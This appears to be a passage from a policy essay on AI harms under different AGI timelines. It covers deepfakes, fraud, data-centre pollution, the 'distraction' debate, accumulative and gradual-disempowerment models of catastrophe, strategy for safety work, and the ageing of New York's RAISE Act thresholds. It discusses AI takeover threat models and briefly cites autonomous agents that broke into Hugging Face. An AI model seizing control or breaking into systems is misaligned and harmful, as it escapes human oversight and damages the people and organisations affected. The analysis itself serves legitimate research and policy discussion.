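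A 265-fold rise in a year cannot be put into the formula, because no harm grows at that rate for long. The rise happened because video generators had become good enough. The level at which the number of victims settles matters more, and it depends on how easy the tools are to get and how likely the police are to catch someone who uses them.

Governments have responded faster than they usually do. xAI restricted Grok's image editing in January after an international outcry. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But platforms remove images only after they have been published, and copies survive elsewhere. Nobody can recall an open-weight image model either, so people will always be able to make deepfakes, even if laws make them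 rarer.

Losses from AI-assisted fraud are harder to separate from those of ordinary fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated colleagues. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023, but that total does not show how much of the crime involved AI. Most of these scams worked before AI existed, but AI lets criminals run more of them, in better prose and in more languages.

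Fraud is also the harm that AGI seems least likely to end. Banks would have better defences, but an AI as capable as a skilled professional could run a long deception against each of a million victims. A late AGI may therefore mean less total harm from fraud, so the case for acting now has to rest on other grounds.

### Electricity and pollution from data centres

The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption. It expected their use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Only part of this electricity is for AI, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

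That forecast implies growth of about 14% a year. If the damage grew at the same rate, a 20-year wait would bring 15 times the total harm of a five-year wait. If cleaner power cut the damage from each unit of electricity by 5% a year, it would bring nine times as much. Both figures assume that the industry keeps expanding until 2046, which is unlikely given the limits on chips, power and money. If AGI arrives late and spending stays level, the harm each year would be large but steady.

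The global share understates the harm to people who live near the sites. To open its Colossus data centre in Memphis quickly, xAI brought in gas turbines that emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Environmental lawyers counted up to 35 turbines, and the county did not issue an air permit until July 2025, when it allowed 15. Communities near such sites have begun to resist, and developers have cancelled some American projects.

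This harm is partly entrenched for a reason unrelated to AI. A gas-fired power station that opens in 2028 can run for 30 years, and much of the carbon dioxide it emits will stay in the air for centuries. AGI might help invent cleaner sources of energy, but it would also use a huge amount of electricity. Total emissions therefore depend less on when AGI arrives than on what kind of power stations companies build in the next few years.

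### What incident databases leave out

Growth rates like these come from scattered sources because nobody measures AI harm as a whole. The nearest thing to an overall record is the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports. It counts the whole Dutch affair as one incident, as it would a single fake video of a politician. The entry, *Incident 101*, lists the developer as "unknown" and includes the tax authority itself among the parties harmed.

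The count can therefore rise because AI is doing more damage or because journalists are writing about it more, and it could fall because a harm has become too common to be news. Harms that victims don't know about rarely appear in the count, and the Dutch commission said that citizens often don't know the state is profiling them. Slow and widely shared damage, such as dirtier air or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, doesn't happen on a particular date.

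Most such lists also leave out employment effects, though the gap in jobs for young workers in exposed occupations may be among AI's larger harms so far.

To estimate r properly, researchers would need to ask a fixed sample of people the same questions each year, as crime surveys do. An estimate for any one harm would be far more useful than a longer list of incidents.

### Whether talk of AGI distracts from present harms

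Critics of AI companies and of some safety campaigners say that talk of AGI and extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this charge in its headline, which said to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, objects to "longtermists", who give great weight to the far future. It argues that their focus on a rogue superintelligence distracts from present damage and leads them to neglect other long-term dangers, such as climate change. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that nobody should treat AGI as inevitable.

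If AGI is 20 or more years away, critics who say that warnings about it distract from present-day harms have a stronger case, because those warnings would have taken up attention for decades before it arrived.

The usual reply is that people can care about both present and future harms. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want regulators to address the two kinds of risk together. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, compares the dispute with risk management in general, where a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention even when other dangers are more certain. Some people suspected that a 2023 statement on extinction risk was an industry ploy. Volunteers who had helped organise it responded in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

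*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. In this version, the talk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may also have caused the talk of extinction. More investment also need not reduce concern about present harms, since companies worry about immediate harms that damage their brands.

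In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

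In the first study, headlines about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

In the second study, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third study. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs.

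The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both risks highly, but a regulator with 50 inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the dispute, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI have made well-documented harms less visible. The experiments also did not test the effect of years of such headlines.

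The two concerns can also reinforce each other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. The state lawsuits of October 2026 combine the two concerns by citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face alongside claims about suicide and children's data. Iowa also brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

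### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some philosophers reject the division between present harms and existential risks altogether. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

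The accumulative process has four stages. Something small goes wrong, such as a software fault or a successful disinformation campaign. The effects spread through connected systems and then reinforce one another. For example, people who no longer trust the news stop trusting elections, and a government that fears unrest increases surveillance, which reduces trust further. At some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

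Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which would be six years before AGI in a world where it arrives in 2046. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The 40% figure is a weakness if the story is meant to describe AI far short of AGI, because it is far larger than the job losses seen so far, and AI in the story also does much of the creative work.

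A long wait makes this kind of collapse more likely only if society repairs the damage too slowly. Suppose AI does one unit of damage to public institutions each year, and they repair 10% of the existing damage a year. The total reaches 3.9 units after five years and 8.6 after twenty, and never exceeds ten. If a collapse needs seven units, it comes after 12 years, so an AGI that ended the damage in 2031 would prevent it, but one that arrived in 2046 would be too late. If institutions instead repair 20% a year, the damage never exceeds five units, so no collapse occurs however long the wait. Nobody has measured either the damage or the threshold, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

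*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for a more modest claim that is easier to defend: existing AI can worsen other dangers without being one itself. For instance, a country whose citizens distrust official information would handle a pandemic badly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes another slow route. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work, governments and companies need people less, and people lose the means to make them behave well. This can happen without any AI seizing power, because each company and ministry hands over decisions to keep up with competitors that have become faster and cheaper by doing so. The paper cites earlier work by Paul Christiano, who warned of a slow catastrophe in which AI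 makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. The Dutch tax office is a small example, because it had a reason to recover as much money as possible to prove that its system was efficient.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both theories and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption fails if AGI is late because AI has stalled. Governments would then still need human workers in 2046, and those workers would still have bargaining power. Full disempowerment probably requires AI that can do most people's jobs, which is close to the definition of AGI, so gradual disempowerment is better understood as a catastrophe without a takeover than as one without AGI. A partial version could still happen during a long wait, especially in tasks such as fraud control, where the people affected had little power to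 begin with.

### Absolute and relative weight

Present harms matter more in absolute terms if AGI arrives late, because they last longer. That alone doesn't justify moving limited money from preventing a later catastrophe to reducing present harms, because the choice also depends on how a long wait affects the catastrophe.

Suppose a donation to reduce present harms prevents ten units of harm if AGI is five years away and 60 if it is twenty years away. The same donation to prevent a later catastrophe is worth:

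chance of catastrophe × size of the loss × share of the risk that the donation removes

If this is 1,000 units whether AGI comes early or late, present harms are six times as important relative to the catastrophe when AGI comes late, but the catastrophe still ranks far ahead. For a donor with these values, the ranking changes only if a late catastrophe is less likely or if work done now does less to prevent it.

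A slower approach to AGI could give people time to make it safe, which might halve the chance of disaster and reduce the donation's value from 1,000 to 500. Safety research on today's models could also go out of date. If it loses 15% of its usefulness each year, the extra 15 years alone would cut the donation's value from 1,000 to about 87. Together, the two changes would reduce it to about 44, below the 60 for present harms.

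A long wait could also make safety work done now more valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources before the critical period. A donation that trains researchers, who then train others, could be worth more by 2046 than by 2031. How to divide safety work between early and late AGI dates is a separate question, but anyone who cites long timelines as a reason to prioritise work on present harms has to take a view on it.

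If Kasirzadeh is right, the effects of the two donations in the comparison also overlap, because some spending on present harms reduces the chance of catastrophe. An agency that can find and correct a discriminatory algorithm in one year instead of five would be useful whether the next failure was another benefits scandal or something far worse.

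## Dividing safety and policy work between early and late arrival

People who work on AI safety or policy have to choose projects without knowing when AGI will arrive. Someone who spends five years training researchers may finish too late if AGI arrives soon. But if everyone works only on emergencies and AGI takes until 2046, the field will have too few trained researchers by then.

### Ord's argument for doing both

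In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warns against two mistakes in planning under uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The first is to respond to expert disagreement by planning for whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who carries on as normal after learning that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The second is to wait for better evidence. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will remain.

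He recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little. Specialists in AI safety already hedge a lot, and may neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department.

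Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book would then be worthless but would otherwise keep its full value V, its expected value is:

0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8V

A ten-year project loses more of its value. Interpolating between Ord's 20% chance within five years and his median of 2038 gives about a 44% chance within ten, which leaves 56% of the value. To match an immediate alternative, the project would have to be about 1.8 times as good before this discount. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

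The 80% figure is a little generous, because a book that comes out a year before transformative AI has had only a year to be read. Ord also says that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. If this doubles its value, a five-year project has to look 2.5 times as good as direct work now (2 ÷ 0.8). In this example, neglect matters more than the risk of finishing too late, and Ord accepts that this is sometimes true.

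### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay for Forethought, agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on early dates. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%. He argues that few people are working on the problem now, and that a near future resembling the present is easier to plan for. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so most safety work can reduce more risk in that case. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AGI is late, but thinks work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AGI is early.

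On the blog Multiplier, T. Levin turns this into a calculation about a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would keep a student out of work in 2027 and 2028, then make each year's work 40% more effective until 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, getting the degree and skipping it come out equal, because seven years of ordinary work have the same effect as five years of work that is 40% more effective.

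Levin objects that people will make some of the most important decisions after AI arrives, so its arrival is not a deadline. Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin then gives triple weight to work before 2029, because each person has more influence while few others are involved. The table leaves out the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference.

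| Period | Importance of decisions | Influence multiplier | Value without the degree | Value with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | | 90 | 63 |

Without the multiplier, the degree comes out ahead, 63 to 60. With it, starting work at once comes out well ahead. The result changes when the multiplier passes 1.2, so even a modest advantage for early work favors starting at once. But Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", because they come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. Even with a multiplier of three, a degree that doubled the student's effectiveness would produce a tie.

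Another commenter on Ord's essay disputes that the field is well prepared for early arrival. In the commenter's view, much research on problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) rests on the unstated assumption that there will be years to apply the results. The commenter thinks too few people are trying to secure that time, for example by campaigning for a pause.

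### How the level of risk changes the answer

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to focus on early arrival and reasons to focus on late arrival, and two of them depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, while someone who thinks it is nearly certain may see late arrival as the only real chance of success.

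A simple model shows why. If a given amount of work multiplies the odds of a good outcome by a fixed factor, a small effort changes the probability of disaster, p, roughly in proportion to:

p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the risk, is largest when p is 50%. An optimist might put the risk at 30% if AGI is early and 5% if it is late. The products are then 0.21 and 0.048, so the same work achieves over four times as much in the early case. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 99% and 70%, the products are 0.0099 and 0.21. The pessimist should therefore prefer the late case, where the same work achieves about 21 times as much. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive can thus have good reasons to work on different things.

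Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from short-term to long-term plans than the reverse, although nobody can build a community quickly at the last minute. He leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, around 2033 on Ord's figures. He thinks staff at leading AI companies should plan for earlier dates and school students for later ones.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

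Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor give the most detailed reply to the case for early dates in a research note for Forethought. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, which is close to the earliest date that counts as a long timeline.

MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

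value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without a takeover

Each estimated the second term by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Taylor's figures for 2027 are 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21. The product is 0.27 for 2035 and 0.16 for 2045, although the note gives the 2045 figure as 0.14. MacAskill's products for the same years are far lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but are also highest for 2035. Very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize control, while a long wait makes it more likely that an authoritarian China leads.

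By Taylor's figures, a person should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce takeover risk by 29% more there than in the 2035 case. By MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. According to the note, researchers and officials who can start useful work immediately probably meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, so they should aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve the world that follows a safe transition should tentatively aim for 2045, because a takeover is probably less likely in that case.

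Growth in resources is another reason to wait. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates its resources would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large by 2035 and 6 to 69 times as large by 2045. But the movement could lose its money or drift from its aims, and by then governments may be doing much of the work.

MacAskill and Taylor say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day, so their ranking of the three dates is weak evidence. Their division of labour is more convincing because it depends on how quickly each person or donor can act. It also fits *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post arguing that anyone who changes strategy with every new model probably needs a more robust plan.

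### What a long wait would do to safety work

Safety advocates would lose credibility if they became known for predicting dates that passed without incident. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. A commenter on his essay argued that the scenario should have used a later year. One of its co-authors replied that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters cannot rule out an arrival before 2030 and think one before 2040 is likely. That statement would still look wrong in 2046 if AGI had not arrived, but it would hold up much longer than a prediction of 2027.

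Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI have already made AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. He still wants much more safety work, and says that even 10 or 20 years is not long.

A crash in AI shares could hurt credibility and funding at the same time. In *AI stocks could crash* (2024), Benjamin Todd estimated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half in a year. If that chance stayed constant and each year were independent, the probability of at least one such fall in 20 years would be 96%. Todd expected a crash to make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists and make new laws harder to pass for some years.

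Many safety donors hold AI shares. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Most of its money has come from a Facebook fortune, and Anthropic's staff are becoming major donors too. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and raises the concern that the company's employees could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. A foundation with 70% of its wealth in AI shares would lose 35% of its wealth if those shares halved in value.

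Some donors hold these shares deliberately, a strategy called mission hedging. They will have more money if AI advances quickly and the danger grows, and less if it stalls. This suits emergency work, but it leaves less money for training and basic research when progress is slow, which is when they have the most time to produce results. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* adds that AI shares might also collapse because AGI is going badly, just when safety groups need money most. Donors who want to support twenty-year projects could keep enough money for several years of grants in safer assets. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, however, predicts that there will be a huge financial crash but that it will not dry up the movement's funding.

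Despite these losses, the field would have time for work that cannot be rushed. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. MacAskill and Taylor mention politicians who rise from state to national office, and a community of safety researchers in China, which would matter more if China led in AI. Even with a ten-year slump in funding, a student who starts a PhD in 2027 would have time to become the head of a laboratory before 2046.

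### Which rules of 2026 would still work in 2046

Laws can also be fitted too closely to one date. Only some of the rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would age well. The act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a developer of such a model and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it annually.

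New York lawmakers have already replaced the spending threshold in their frontier AI law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law applied to developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a single model and over $100 million in total. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more computing power each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $5 million in about 13 years. By 2040 the original law could have missed models trained with as much computing power as today's biggest.

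The revenue threshold has the opposite problem. It isn't linked to prices, so at 2.5% annual inflation, $500 million in 2046 will be worth about $305 million in today's money, and the rule will reach smaller firms. It will still cover today's leaders if they survive. OpenAI's revenue, for example, would have to fall by 99% to drop below it. But a laboratory that had spent $2 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would escape the extra duties, although the original law would have covered it. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the act's fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

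| Provision | What it relies on | Likely position in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers having large sales | Covers smaller firms, misses laboratories without sales |
| 10²⁶ calculations | Today's training methods | Misses efficient, dangerous models and covers some harmless ones |
| Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Today's prices | Worth about 40% less |
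| Catastrophic risk from a frontier model, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The amount of harm and the computing threshold | Harm test still usable, though $1 billion will be worth less, but misses models below the threshold |
| Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | A regulator able to act on them | Still useful for the models the act covers |
| Annual recommendations for changing the law, from 2028 | Lawmakers willing to act | Up to 19 chances to update it |

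The computing threshold would probably age worst, for the same reason as the ban in Decentralised Mayhem. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 50% a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take about 3 × 10²² in 2046. The maximum fine for a first violation is already small, equal to about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut it from $10 million to $1 million.

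The definition of catastrophic risk includes a test of harm that would still make sense in 2046. But the definition applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover a dangerous model below the computing threshold. It also covers only single incidents, so it would exclude a case like the Dutch benefits affair, in which a faulty system ruined thousands of families over 15 years.

New York is also creating institutions that could outlast the thresholds. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, and a separate state office has opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes a centre that will test whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them. The registration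 office is funded by the large developers it oversees.

The office can write rules to carry out the act and ask for more reporting, but the act does not expressly let it change the revenue or computing thresholds. Lawmakers could give it that power and link the dollar amounts to inflation. These changes would not delay the duties that begin in January, so they would not weaken the law if AGI came early.
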